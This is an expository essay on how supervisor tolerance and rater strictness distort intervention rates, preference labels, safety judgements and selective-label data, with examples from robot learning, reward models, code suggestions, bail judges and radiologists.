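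The inference is sound for the simulated hand because a fixed rule triggers each intervention, but a person's threshold can change. People tend to give a robot less feedback as a session goes on, and they may come to trust it, as drivers did after watching a car handle incidents safely.

The table shows two explanations for the same hypothetical curve. In both, the shortfalls of the robot's actions are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and the supervisor steps in when a shortfall exceeds a threshold.

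| Training round | Steps with an intervention | Robot improves: its largest shortfall (threshold stays at 0.30) | Supervisor relaxes: the threshold (largest shortfall stays at 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.33 | 0.45 |

By the fourth round, the average shortfall has dropped from 0.25 to 0.17 in the first case and has not changed in the second. The spacecraft that avoided landing would also produce a falling curve, even with a constant supervisor and no useful learning.

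A change in the supervisor's tolerance also alters the training. Under RLIF, actions that were penalized in the first round are not penalized in the fourth, so the robot may return to behavior it had started to lose. *Q-OIL*'s bonus shrinks as interventions become rarer, as intended when the robot is improving, but it shrinks too early if interventions are rarer only because the supervisor is tired.

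The usual safeguard is to test the robot without a supervisor and count successes, as Luo and colleagues and *Q-OIL* both did. On the backpack task, *Q-OIL*'s robot succeeded in 50% of 30 attempts and the alternative in none, so fewer interventions did go with better performance. The evidence is weaker for a coffee-bean pouring task, where the success rates were 70% and 30% over ten attempts each, a gap that could easily be chance.

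Success tests show whether the robot improved, but they don't detect changes in the supervisor's threshold for stepping in. A laboratory could check for these by occasionally running the original, untrained policy without telling the supervisor. In the fourth round, the supervisor would still intervene on 40% of that policy's steps in the table's first case, but on 10% in the second.

### Automatic takeovers

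Some researchers have tried to automate the timing of interventions. *AutoIntervene* (2026) focuses on when an intervention ends, which also depends on a threshold. People often keep control after the robot has recovered, which fills the data with situations it could already handle. The system instead returns control automatically once the situation and the robot's proposed action resemble earlier demonstrations. Over two rounds of training on seven tasks, this raised the average success rate by 49.1 percentage points, more than manual switching did.

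*UniIntervene++* trains a second agent to decide when to intervene, what to do and when to stop, with a human as a safety backstop. The number of human takeovers then depends on the competence of both the robot and the second agent, as well as the person's threshold for stepping in.

An automatic trigger applies the same threshold on every shift, but someone still has to choose that threshold. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) points out that accurate interventions and a light workload for the supervisor don't guarantee useful training data, since a takeover can come too late to cover the skill the robot lacks. Its system asks the supervisor to take over and uses each completed intervention to adjust the threshold for the next request. The request rate can therefore change during training even if the robot does not. Automating the trigger doesn't make that rate a safer measure of progress unless the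 researchers also report the threshold.

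## Rater strictness in preference data

Language models also learn from human judgements, but the people judging them usually read a finished answer instead of taking over halfway. After a chatbot answers a question about a swollen knee, for example, a paid rater might score the answer, flag it as unsafe or compare it with another. Some raters are stricter than others whatever they are reading, a tendency called rater severity. It affects labelled data much as a tolerance threshold affects an intervention log. How much it distorts the data depends largely on the kind of judgement the rater makes.

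### Where strictness enters

| Format | What the person decides | Threshold involved |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Which of two answers is better | None, if the person is equally strict with both |
| Pairwise choice with a tie option | Which is better, or neither | How big a difference has to be before it counts |
| Rating scale | A score, such as 1 to 5 | How good an answer must be to earn each score |
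| Thumbs up or down | Whether to react, and how | How pleased or annoyed the person must be to bother |
| Safety flag | Safe or unsafe | How much risk is too much |
| Accept or reject in a tool | Whether to use a suggestion | How good it must be to be worth using |

Companies often combine these formats. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from Cohere, describes annotators who score each of two answers from 1 to 5 and can label common faults. They then choose one of five options, from "much better" for one answer, through a tie, to "much better" for the other.

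Developers use such judgements to train a reward model, a program that predicts how much people will like an answer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If strict raters happened to judge most of the cautious medical answers, the reward model could learn to score caution lower, and the chatbot would become less cautious.

### Severity in comparisons and in yes-or-no judgements

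Reward models trained on pairs usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It gives each answer a worth, u, and sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

σ(u_A − u_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 50%. For each pair of answers, the training loss is −log σ(score of the answer the rater chose − score of the other one), which is small when the reward model scores the chosen answer much higher.

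Now suppose that rater r has severity s_r and sees every answer as worth u − s_r. In a comparison, the severity cancels:

(u_A − s_r) − (u_B − s_r) = u_A − u_B.

A rater's strictness, s_r, cancels out when the rater compares two answers, but it affects a yes-or-no judgement of a single answer. The probability of a yes is then σ(u − s_r), where u is the answer's quality and σ is the logistic function. If u = 0, a strict rater with s_r = 1 says yes 27% of the time, and a lenient rater with s_r = −1 says yes 73% of the time.

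If the strict rater judges one model and the lenient rater judges another that is equally good, the models will have acceptance rates of 27% and 73%. In log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), these rates are −1 and +1, a difference of 2. An analyst who ignored the difference between the raters would conclude that the second model was better by 2, enough to win 88% of direct comparisons. Collecting more ratings from the same two people in the same way would make the analyst more confident in this wrong conclusion.

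Assigning answers to raters at random removes the advantage but leaves a smaller error. If each rater makes half the judgements, an answer with u = 1 is accepted 69% of the time, which suggests a lead of only 0.8 over an answer with u = 0.

Comparisons cancel only the strictness that a rater applies equally to both answers. A rater who dislikes long answers is stricter with the longer one, and that difference remains. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives the Bradley-Terry model's randomness from annotators' biases, which must differ between the two answers to have any effect. *BA-DPO* (2026) is designed to correct such biases. It adds a term for a feature that developers have declared a source of bias, with a separate coefficient for each annotator, and drops the term after training. The method requires developers to know in advance which feature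 to correct for and to have a record of which annotator gave each label.

### How ties bring the threshold back

A tie option gives each rater a new threshold for how much better one answer must be before the rater will choose it. The Rao-Kupper model (1967) adds this threshold to the Bradley-Terry model, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) uses it to train language models. If answer A scores d higher than answer B and the rater's threshold is w, the rater prefers A with probability σ(d − w), prefers B with probability σ(−d − w), and otherwise declares a tie.

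The table compares two hypothetical raters who judge the same pairs, in which the better answer leads by 1.

| | Decisive rater (w = 0.2) | Reluctant rater (w = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the better answer | 69% | 38% |
| Declares a tie | 8% | 55% |
| Prefers the worse answer | 23% | 8% |
| Better answer's win rate, ties dropped | 75% | 83% |
| Better answer's win rate, ties counted as half a win | 73% | 65% |

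The two raters see the same difference in quality, but the one who is more reluctant to pick a winner calls more ties. Dropping ties makes the better answer's lead look larger with that rater than with the other, while counting each tie as half a win makes it look smaller. *Command A* counts ties as half a win in its published win rates.

Tie widths also determine which comparisons remain when developers drop ties. The reluctant rater makes a choice in 36% of pairs of equal worth and in 83% of pairs where one answer leads by 3. The decisive rater does so in 90% and 98%. If each rater labels 100 pairs of equal worth, 71% of the remaining choices will come from the decisive rater. People who rarely declare ties therefore have the most influence on close calls, even if their taste is unusual.

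Dropping ties would do less harm under a different model, Davidson's from 1970, which makes a tie's probability proportional to the geometric mean of the two answers' probabilities of winning. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* explains that once the ties are gone, the odds between the two answers are exactly those of the Bradley-Terry model. Reluctant raters would still contribute fewer comparisons, but those comparisons would not exaggerate the lead. Choosing between the two models requires data that include ties, and *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) names the lack of real human preference data with ties as a limitation of its experiments.

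On Chatbot Arena, an evaluation website, users compare answers from two anonymous models and can declare a tie. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, rising to 21.1% for closely matched models. This fits the idea that people declare ties when they see little difference.

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found much less support for it. In its three datasets from the same site, 30–40% of votes were draws, and draws were hardly more common between models with similar ratings. Draws were 37% more common on very easy questions and 35% more common on highly objective ones. Ignoring draws when updating the models' ratings made predictions of later votes slightly more accurate, even though those votes included draws. The two studies used different samples and may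 have handled "both are bad" votes differently. Neither measured how readily individual users declare a draw.

Analysts can also create ties themselves. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The participants talked to 21 language models and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. To rank the models, the researchers converted the scores into comparisons with a tie threshold of 5 points. Suppose one person uses the whole slider and puts two answers 16 points apart, while another uses only a quarter of it and puts them 4 points apart. They may see the same difference in quality, but the analysis would record a preference for the first person and a tie for the second.

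Coarse scores can produce even more ties. In an experiment with a language model as the judge, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found that scoring answers one at a time left 59.8% of pairs tied, compared with 3.9% when the judge saw both answers together. In most of the tied pairs one answer was better, and the judge picked it 78.5% of the time when it compared the two directly.

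### The Rasch model

Developers who need scores and not just comparisons can estimate each rater's severity and subtract it. The standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which researchers in educational testing use to mark essays fairly. It treats a rating as a series of steps up the scale. For an answer of quality θ, the log-odds that a rater gives score k and not k − 1 are

θ − b − s − τ_k,

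where b is the difficulty of the criterion, s is the rater's severity and τ_k is the difficulty of reaching that score. A high mark for factual accuracy may be easier to earn than one for coverage, for example, and b accounts for that. With one criterion and only two possible scores, the formula reduces to the yes-or-no case above.

The statistical model can separate severity from quality only if raters overlap. Suppose the strict rater judges only model A and the lenient rater only model B. Acceptance rates of 27% and 73% could then mean that the models are equally good and the raters have severities of s = 1 and s = −1, or that the raters are equally strict and the models differ in quality by 2. But if both raters also judge some of the same answers, and the lenient rater's log-odds of accepting them are 2 higher, the difference must lie in the raters. The overlap can be indirect. If Ana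 shares answers with Ben, and Ben shares others with Carla, the statistical model can compare Ana with Carla.

Each rater also has to judge enough answers for their severity to be estimated. According to *Command A*, about 65 annotators contribute to an evaluation of 800 comparisons, which is about twelve each if every comparison goes to one person. Twelve yes-or-no judgements would give a 95% interval of about 1.1 either side of a rater's severity, too wide to tell an average rater from a strict one with s = 1. Scores from 1 to 5 carry more information, but twelve is still a small number of them.

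*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the model to news summaries that OpenAI had collected. Fifteen trained raters had scored each summary from 1 to 7 on four criteria. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models but also human writers and a baseline that copied each article's first three sentences. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also tended to stay in the middle of the scale, which hides differences between good and bad summaries.

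In the raw averages, T5 scored highest among the language models. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback scored highest, ahead of T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw scores misrepresented how the models compared, because some models had lenient raters and others had harsh ones.

That explanation is open to doubt, because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. Each source therefore had a fairly similar mix of strict and lenient raters, and a rater who takes a point off everything hardly changes the ranking. The new ranking may owe more to how raters used the scale, or to raters being stricter with some sources than with others. The researchers also had to fit a separate model for each source because they could not estimate a combined one, and results from separate models are hard to put on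 a common scale. They describe the results as a proof of concept.

### Strictness in safety labels

Safety labels are usually yes-or-no judgements, so a rater's strictness affects them directly. *aipsy-judge* (2026) used three language models to look for failures in how chatbots handle psychologically sensitive conversations. The table shows the share of turns flagged by the strictest judge and by Gemini, which was always the most lenient. The last column is calculated from these rates.

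| Type of failure | Readiest judge | Gemini | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis handling | 30.8% (Claude) | 9.7% | 1.4 |
| Boundary safety | 28.6% (GPT-5) | 5.4% | 1.9 |
| Advice safety | 15.3% (Claude) | 1.5% | 2.5 |

These gaps are about as large as the difference of 2 between the strict and lenient raters in the example. A company could cut its chatbot's reported boundary failures by four-fifths just by replacing GPT-5 with Gemini as the judge. The rates don't show which judge is right, since Gemini may be missing real failures or the others may be flagging harmless turns. The strictest judge also changes with the type of failure, so a single severity value per judge would not fully describe how the judges differ.

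Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, made a much larger comparison of language models with people, using 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness on ten questions. Seventy comments had more than 200 ratings each, which provided the overlap needed to put everyone on one scale. All nine of the main language models they tested marked comments as hateful more readily than the median person did.

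In a wider test of 33 models, more capable ones tended to flag less, though capability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, four of the nine main models became clearly less likely to give a more hateful rating, with the odds falling by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. The comments hadn't changed, so a developer who reordered a questionnaire between two evaluations could mistake the effect for an improvement in safety.

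The rule for combining answers can magnify small differences between raters. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 people each judged the same 350 chatbot conversations on 16 safety questions. If a rater answered yes to any question, the conversation counted as unsafe for that rater. Suppose a conversation is harmless and a rater has a 1% chance of answering yes to each question, independently. The rater will call it unsafe 15% of the time, compared with 39% if the chance is 3% per question.

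Safety experts also labelled the DICES conversations, and they disagreed with the majority of the other raters in 34% of cases. In 30% of all cases the experts called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe, while the reverse happened in 4%. Random mistakes are unlikely to explain this imbalance. The experts may have had a lower threshold for calling something unsafe, or may have recognised dangers that the others missed.

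Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. That is sensible, but a rater who honestly found nothing unsafe would also label every conversation the same way, so such checks can remove the most lenient and the strictest raters along with the careless ones.

### Adjusting rewards for each person

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrected a reward model's predictions for 1,394 of the PRISM participants. The method predicts each person's score as

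slope × reward + offset,

where the offset captures how generous the person is and the slope captures how far they spread their scores. Many people had given only a few ratings, so the method pulls each estimate towards the population average. The weight on a person's own data is τ² / (τ² + V), where τ² is how much people really vary and V is the uncertainty in that person's estimate. Suppose offsets vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, and someone's scores seem to be 20 points too low, with a standard error of 10. The weight is one half, so the method adjusts by 10 points. With four times as many ratings, it would adjust by 16.

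The correction reduced the typical prediction error by 8.6%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points on the 100-point scale. Adjusting only the offset reduced it by 7.5%, and adjusting only the slope reduced it by 0.7%. Differences in generosity are therefore real and worth correcting, but most of the error has other causes.

The reward model's accuracy at predicting which of two answers a person preferred necessarily stayed at 68.3%, because shifting or stretching someone's scale doesn't change the order of their scores. Raj's correction matters when the size of a score is important, such as when developers average ratings from different people or use them directly as rewards. It made predictions worse with about three ratings per person and became useful from five.

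### Training on accepted code suggestions

Rating answers takes time, so some companies train their models on what users do anyway. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the company trains the model behind Tab on whether programmers accept its suggestions. The model handles over 400 million requests a day.

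In the simplified version they describe, the model earns 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when it predicts at least a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and possible jumps to other parts of the code.

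The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but saw fewer unwanted ones. For example, if they had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject 49 instead of 70. This helps people who find bad suggestions distracting.

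Which suggestions the 25% rule hides depends on who uses the editor. The strict person from the earlier example would accept a suggestion with u = −0.5 18% of the time, and the lenient one 62%. If both kinds of user are equally common and the model can't tell them apart, the average is 40% and the model shows the suggestion. If 90% of requests come from strict users, the average is 23% and the model hides it from everyone, including lenient users, who would accept it more often than not. Once the suggestion is hidden, the editor collects no more data on whether anyone wants it.

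Cursor's training method needs reactions to the current model, so the company collects new data after each update, which takes one and a half to two hours. Even with new data, users may accept suggestions with less thought as they come to trust the model.

A company can check for careless acceptance by measuring whether users keep the suggestions they accept. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new model for its coding assistant, Copilot, had a 12% higher acceptance rate and produced 20% more characters that users both accepted and kept. Keeping code is better evidence of its quality than accepting it, although users can also keep code with bugs for a long time.

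### What an ignored suggestion means

A programmer who types past a suggestion may think it is wrong, but they may also have missed it, already started typing the same line, or read it and written their own version of the idea. Cursor aims to discourage suggestions that users don't accept, so all of these cases count against the model. Some robot-learning methods instead assume that a supervisor who does nothing is satisfied.

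Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, express the problem as a product:

observed feedback = preference × action.

Each term is 0 or 1. When a user copies an answer, we know they liked it and acted. When they don't, they may have disliked it, or liked it but had no reason to copy it.

Suppose users like 60% of a chatbot's factual answers and 60% of its casual ones, but copy 90% of the factual answers they like and only 10% of the casual ones. They then copy 54% of all factual answers and 6% of all casual ones, so a reward model that treated every uncopied answer as bad would rate the factual answers nine times as highly. But users liked 57% of the casual answers they didn't copy, compared with 13% of the factual ones.

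Wang and colleagues train one model to estimate preference and another to estimate how likely the user is to act, and use both to interpret the answers that got no reaction. They prove that the result is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct, but getting them right is difficult, because a copying rate of 6% would also occur if users liked 10% of the answers and copied 60% of those. The experiments used datasets with explicit ratings and hid some of them by rules the researchers chose, so they don't show how well the method works when real users don't react. A company could test it by asking a random sample of users whether an answer they had ignored was useful.

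Thumbs-up data has similar problems. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chatbots in commercial use, reports that a model trained to predict thumbs-up agreed well with an ordinary reward model in a small study. But users often gave no reaction to a clarifying question and saved their approval for the final answer, so the predictor scored long answers above questions. Users also tended to react at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped training directly on these predictions and used them only as an additional score for ranking candidate answers.

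### Differences that reflect values

So far, we have treated severity as an error to remove. Many researchers object that people who label safety differently may have good reasons, and that correcting for severity would erase their views. Aroyo and colleagues deliberately describe the differences between their raters as diversity rather than bias.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) describes a conversation from the DICES data in which a user tells a chatbot that they are going to look for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when they return. Of 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. The share who called it unsafe was 70% among Black raters and 36% among White raters, a gap of 1.4 in log-odds, which is the same as the gap between Claude and Gemini on crisis handling. Subtracting this gap would treat the Black raters as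 too strict, when they may have better understood what the words meant.

The example was chosen to illustrate disagreement and involves only 48 Black and White raters, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are. But it does suggest comparing raters across topics. Someone who flags more conversations of every kind may be stricter in general, while a difference that appears mainly in conversations about race more likely reflects knowledge or values. Sachdeva and Boudol ran a similar check on their nine language models and found that strictness often depended on which group a comment attacked. Even a general difference can reflect values, though, since some people believe chatbots should meet a higher standard on everything.

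PRISM provides evidence of disagreement that strictness can't easily explain. Its rankings compare scores that the same person gave to different models, so a general tendency to give low scores cancels out. Even so, Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Chance or differences in what people talked about may explain some of this, and Kirk and colleagues warn that even samples of 100 people produce noisy rankings. No model was the favourite of a majority. In the US sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being someone's first choice among the four they saw.

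Demographic groups are a poor substitute for individual views, however. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated how harmful the same 150 prompts were. Demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed the traits to interact, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Raj likewise found that only gender was clearly linked to how generously PRISM participants scored, and that it explained less than 2% of the differences. A company whose raters match the census therefore can't assume that it has captured the range of opinion.

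Whether to correct ratings for a rater's strictness depends on what the ratings are for. The correction helps a developer choose the better of two versions of a chatbot, because a rater's general strictness obscures the comparison. But a developer deciding whether a chatbot is safe enough to release needs to know how much risk people will accept, and the correction removes that information. Pairwise comparisons don't provide it either, because a rater can prefer the less dangerous of two dangerous answers.

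*Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* proposes a compromise for labelling racist texts. It groups annotators with similar perspectives and estimates each person's threshold within the group, so one person's strictness need not obscure a view the group shares. Raj's method instead pulls everyone towards a single average, most strongly those with few ratings, and it made predictions worse for 28% of participants. If people from small minorities tend to contribute fewer ratings, their scores will lose more of what makes them distinctive. Raj recommends checking their results separately when rare, extreme opinions matter to the decision.

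## Telling strictness from skill among radiologists and judges

Researchers can measure a rater's severity because several people can score the same answer. In a bail hearing or a hospital emergency department, usually only one judge or radiologist handles each case, and the decision prevents anyone from seeing some of the evidence about whether it was right. Economists can still partly separate strictness from skill if cases are assigned to the decision-makers almost at random.

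### What a bail decision hides

At a bail hearing in New York, the judge has to predict whether the defendant will return to court if released, and the court finds out only if the judge releases them. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) covers people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date, but nobody knows how many of the rest would have.

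Data with this gap have selective labels. A program trained on them learns the risk among people judges released, which can differ greatly from the risk among all defendants. Suppose judges release young defendants only if a parent has come to court, but the record doesn't mention parents. Young defendants will look reliable, so the program will recommend releasing even those who come without a parent. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the general problem that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions it is meant to improve.

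A supervisor who lets an agent carry on is like a judge who releases a defendant. Intervening is like jailing the defendant, and a tolerant supervisor is like a lenient judge.

### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) introduced a method called contraction, which compares a program with human judges without guessing what jailed defendants would have done. In a hypothetical example, it works like this:

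1. Find the most lenient judge. This judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 900 defendants, so 900 outcomes are known.
2. Rank those 900 by the program's prediction of risk.
3. Choose a stricter judge, who releases 800 of 1,000 similar defendants. Remove the 100 riskiest people from the ranked list, so that 800 remain there too.
4. Count the missed court dates among the remaining 800 and compare them with those among the stricter judge's 800.

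If 95 of the program's 800 missed court, compared with 115 of the stricter judge's 800, the program was better at choosing whom to jail. The method only jails people whom the lenient judge released, so it never releases anyone whose behaviour is unknown.

The same comparison can show whether judges differ only in strictness. If they all ranked defendants' risk the same way, a stricter judge would jail everyone a lenient judge jails, plus the next riskiest people. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by sorting judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants, and the next group's release rate was 6.6 percentage points lower. The second group could have made all its additional jailings from the 12% of defendants the program rated riskiest, but only 33.2% of them came from there.

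The outcomes suggest that the judges had no information that the program lacked. The table shows how much missed court dates fell when the release rate dropped by 6.6 points, depending on who chose the additional people to jail. The first figure is calculated from the release rates.

| Who chose | Fall in missed court dates |
|---|---|
| A lottery | 8% |
| The second most lenient group of judges | 9.9% |
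| The program | 20.1% |

Stricter judges chose which additional defendants to jail barely better than a lottery would have. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a program to predict the judges' decisions, and following its predictions gave better results than the judges' actual decisions did. The influences the program didn't capture, such as a judge's mood or the defendant's appearance, mostly added noise.

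*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found similar inconsistency in decisions about release on bond. Most judges made the same decision in pairs of similar cases only 60–80% of the time, and different judges agreed only slightly more often than chance. Some of those pairs may have differed in ways the data didn't capture. But any of the inconsistency that is noise lowers sensitivity in the signal detection model, and moving the threshold can't remove it.

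Contraction requires a very lenient judge with many cases. It provides no information about the 17.1% of New York defendants whom even the most lenient group of judges jailed. It also requires near-random assignment of cases to judges, so Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges only within the same courthouse, month and day of the week. These comparison groups averaged 909 cases and about 13 judges.

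The method also requires that lenient judges be no better than others at using unrecorded information. If they can recognise unreliable defendants from demeanour, the people they release will be unusually safe, and the judges' skill will be mistaken for the program's.

### Radiologists who diagnosed more and missed more

In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) compared 3,199 radiologists using 4,663,840 chest X-rays they had read for emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration. An X-ray usually went to whoever was on call, so each radiologist should have had a similar mix of cases among patients who came to the same place at similar times.

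Patients diagnosed with pneumonia receive antibiotics, after which it is often impossible to tell whether they had it. Someone who goes home with untreated pneumonia usually gets worse and comes back, so the researchers counted a miss when a patient who was not initially diagnosed received a diagnosis between 12 hours and 10 days after the X-ray.

The radiologists differed widely in how often they diagnosed pneumonia and how often they missed it. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving a patient from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise the chance of a missed pneumonia from 0.2% to 1.8%. These figures are adjusted to leave out X-rays that doctors had probably ordered for other reasons, such as a suspected broken rib.

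If the radiologists had differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed more patients would have missed fewer cases. In fact they missed more.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows why thresholds alone can't produce this pattern. For every possible threshold, it plots the share of sick patients a radiologist diagnoses against the share of healthy patients the radiologist diagnoses by mistake. With an extremely high threshold, both shares are zero. As the threshold falls, both rise until the radiologist diagnoses everyone. Changing the threshold moves the radiologist along the curve, while greater skill puts the radiologist on a higher one.

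The table shows three hypothetical radiologists who each see 1,000 patients, 50 of them with pneumonia. It uses the signal detection model, with thresholds measured from the mean for healthy patients.

| Sensitivity | Threshold | Sick patients diagnosed | Healthy patients diagnosed | Total diagnoses | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 93% | 7% | 110 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 96% | 10% | 140 | 2 |
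| 2 | 1.3 | 76% | 10% | 130 | 12 |

The two radiologists with a sensitivity of 3 are on the same curve, and the one who makes more diagnoses misses fewer cases. The radiologist with a sensitivity of 2 is on a lower curve, and makes more diagnoses than the first radiologist but misses many more cases.

Equal skill also limits how quickly misses can fall. Suppose a radiologist lowers the threshold and diagnoses ten more patients. Misses fall by ten if all ten have pneumonia and stay the same if none do. So each additional diagnosis must reduce misses by between zero and one, and cannot increase them.

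Sicker patients could produce the pattern if they tended to go to radiologists who diagnose a lot. Chan and colleagues checked 77 characteristics of the patients and their X-ray orders. These differed slightly between radiologists across all 104 local units and negligibly in a subset of 44, where the link between diagnoses and misses was even stronger.

If an analyst assumed that all the radiologists were equally skilled, the usual statistical method would give an absurd result from these data: that diagnosing and treating pneumonia makes patients more likely to return with untreated pneumonia.

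### Skill, preference and the choice of threshold

To measure how much skill mattered, Chan and colleagues built a model in which the patient's true condition and the radiologist's impression both follow normal distributions. Their correlation, α, is the radiologist's skill. The radiologist's preference, β, is the cost of a miss relative to the cost of an unneeded diagnosis. If patients have pneumonia when their condition exceeds v, the best threshold for a radiologist is

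(v − √(1 − α²) · Φ⁻¹(β / (1 + β))) / α.

In this model, each radiologist's hit and false-alarm rates form a point on exactly one ROC curve, which gives α. The curve's slope at that point gives β. Where the curve is nearly flat, lowering the threshold adds many false alarms for each additional sick patient found, so a radiologist whose rates fall there must consider a miss much worse than a false alarm.

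Average skill was 0.85, ranging from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. On average, radiologists treated a miss as 6.7 times as bad as an unneeded diagnosis. When the researchers simulated giving everyone the same skill, variation in diagnosis rates fell by 39% and variation in miss rates by 78%. Giving everyone the same preference reduced variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and had no significant effect on misses.

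Skill also affects the choice of threshold. A radiologist who can't read an X-ray clearly and considers missed cases very serious has good reason to diagnose doubtful cases. In Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's *Missed diagnoses*, Gentzkow says it takes "a very good doctor to know when not to do things". If 5.1% of patients have pneumonia, as the paper estimates, the formula gives a radiologist with the average preference a diagnosis rate of 11.8% at the 10th percentile of skill and 9.5% at the 90th.

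An agent's supervisor may likewise step in often because they can't tell which situations are dangerous, and ordering them to step in less would then make things worse. Among radiologists, a simulated rule that imposed one threshold on everyone reduced unneeded diagnoses but increased misses, for a net loss. But pairing radiologists and combining their impressions closed up to 35% of the gap between current practice and perfect diagnosis.

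High intervention rates don't always go with low skill, however. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an invented example with three judges who decide whether people were negligent. The judge who finds the most people liable, 59%, correctly finds 95% of the negligent liable and wrongly finds 5% of the careful liable. For the judge who finds the fewest liable, 51%, those figures are 55% and 45%. Their overall rates are only eight percentage points apart, but their sensitivities, in signal detection terms, are about 3.3 and 0.25.

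### Why the separation is only partial

The radiologists' records show diagnoses and misses, but calculating a hit rate also requires the share of patients who had pneumonia, which nobody observed. That share can't be lower than a radiologist's miss rate or higher than the miss rate plus the diagnosis rate. Chan and colleagues combined these limits across groups of radiologists and put the share between 1.5% and 7.4%. A radiologist who missed pneumonia in 1% of all patients would have caught a third of the cases at the lower limit and 86% at the upper one. The estimate that 5.1% of patients had pneumonia depends on assuming normal distributions.

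Some comparisons are possible without knowing this share. If one radiologist diagnoses more patients than another and also misses more, the first must be less skilled. If misses fall by more than one for each additional diagnosis, the first must be more skilled. Between these two cases, we can't tell from the data who is better. Even these rankings depend on one of the two being better at every threshold, though one person might be better at recognising healthy lungs and the other at recognising sick ones.

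The count of misses also has errors, because some patients went to other hospitals when they got worse and others developed pneumonia only after the X-ray.

### Random assignment of supervisors

A company testing an agent could apply the same methods to its supervisors. It would first assign them at random to drives or sessions with the same version of the agent, so that any differences in their intervention rates beyond chance would come from the supervisors. To compare two versions, it would assign the same supervisors to both, preferably without telling them which version they had.

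The company would also have to record what happens when nobody steps in, including small faults such as rolling through a stop sign. Agent A from the worked example commits 20 faults in 1,000 episodes. The cautious supervisor intervenes 321 times and misses one fault, while the tolerant one intervenes 32 times and misses ten. Any intervention may have prevented a real fault, so the cautious supervisor's record is consistent with anywhere from 1 to 322 faults, and the tolerant supervisor's with 10 to 42. If both saw a similar mix of episodes, the true number should lie in the narrower range, so the more tolerant person's record is more informative, as in contraction.

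This test can fail to detect even large differences in skill. A supervisor with the tolerant person's threshold but half the sensitivity would intervene 25 times and miss 17 faults. That is seven fewer interventions and seven more misses. Two equally skilled people could produce this difference if each of the seven additional interventions had caught a real fault. An analyst might find that implausible but couldn't rule it out.

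Under random assignment, missed faults are a much better basis for comparing agents than interventions. Suppose the cautious and tolerant supervisors each watch 1,000 episodes of Agent A and 1,000 of Agent B, which has twice as many faults. Together they intervene about 353 times with A and 375 times with B, a difference of 6%. But they miss about 11 of A's faults and 23 of B's, which is close to the true ratio of two to one. The comparison works because each supervisor misses the same share of both agents' faults.

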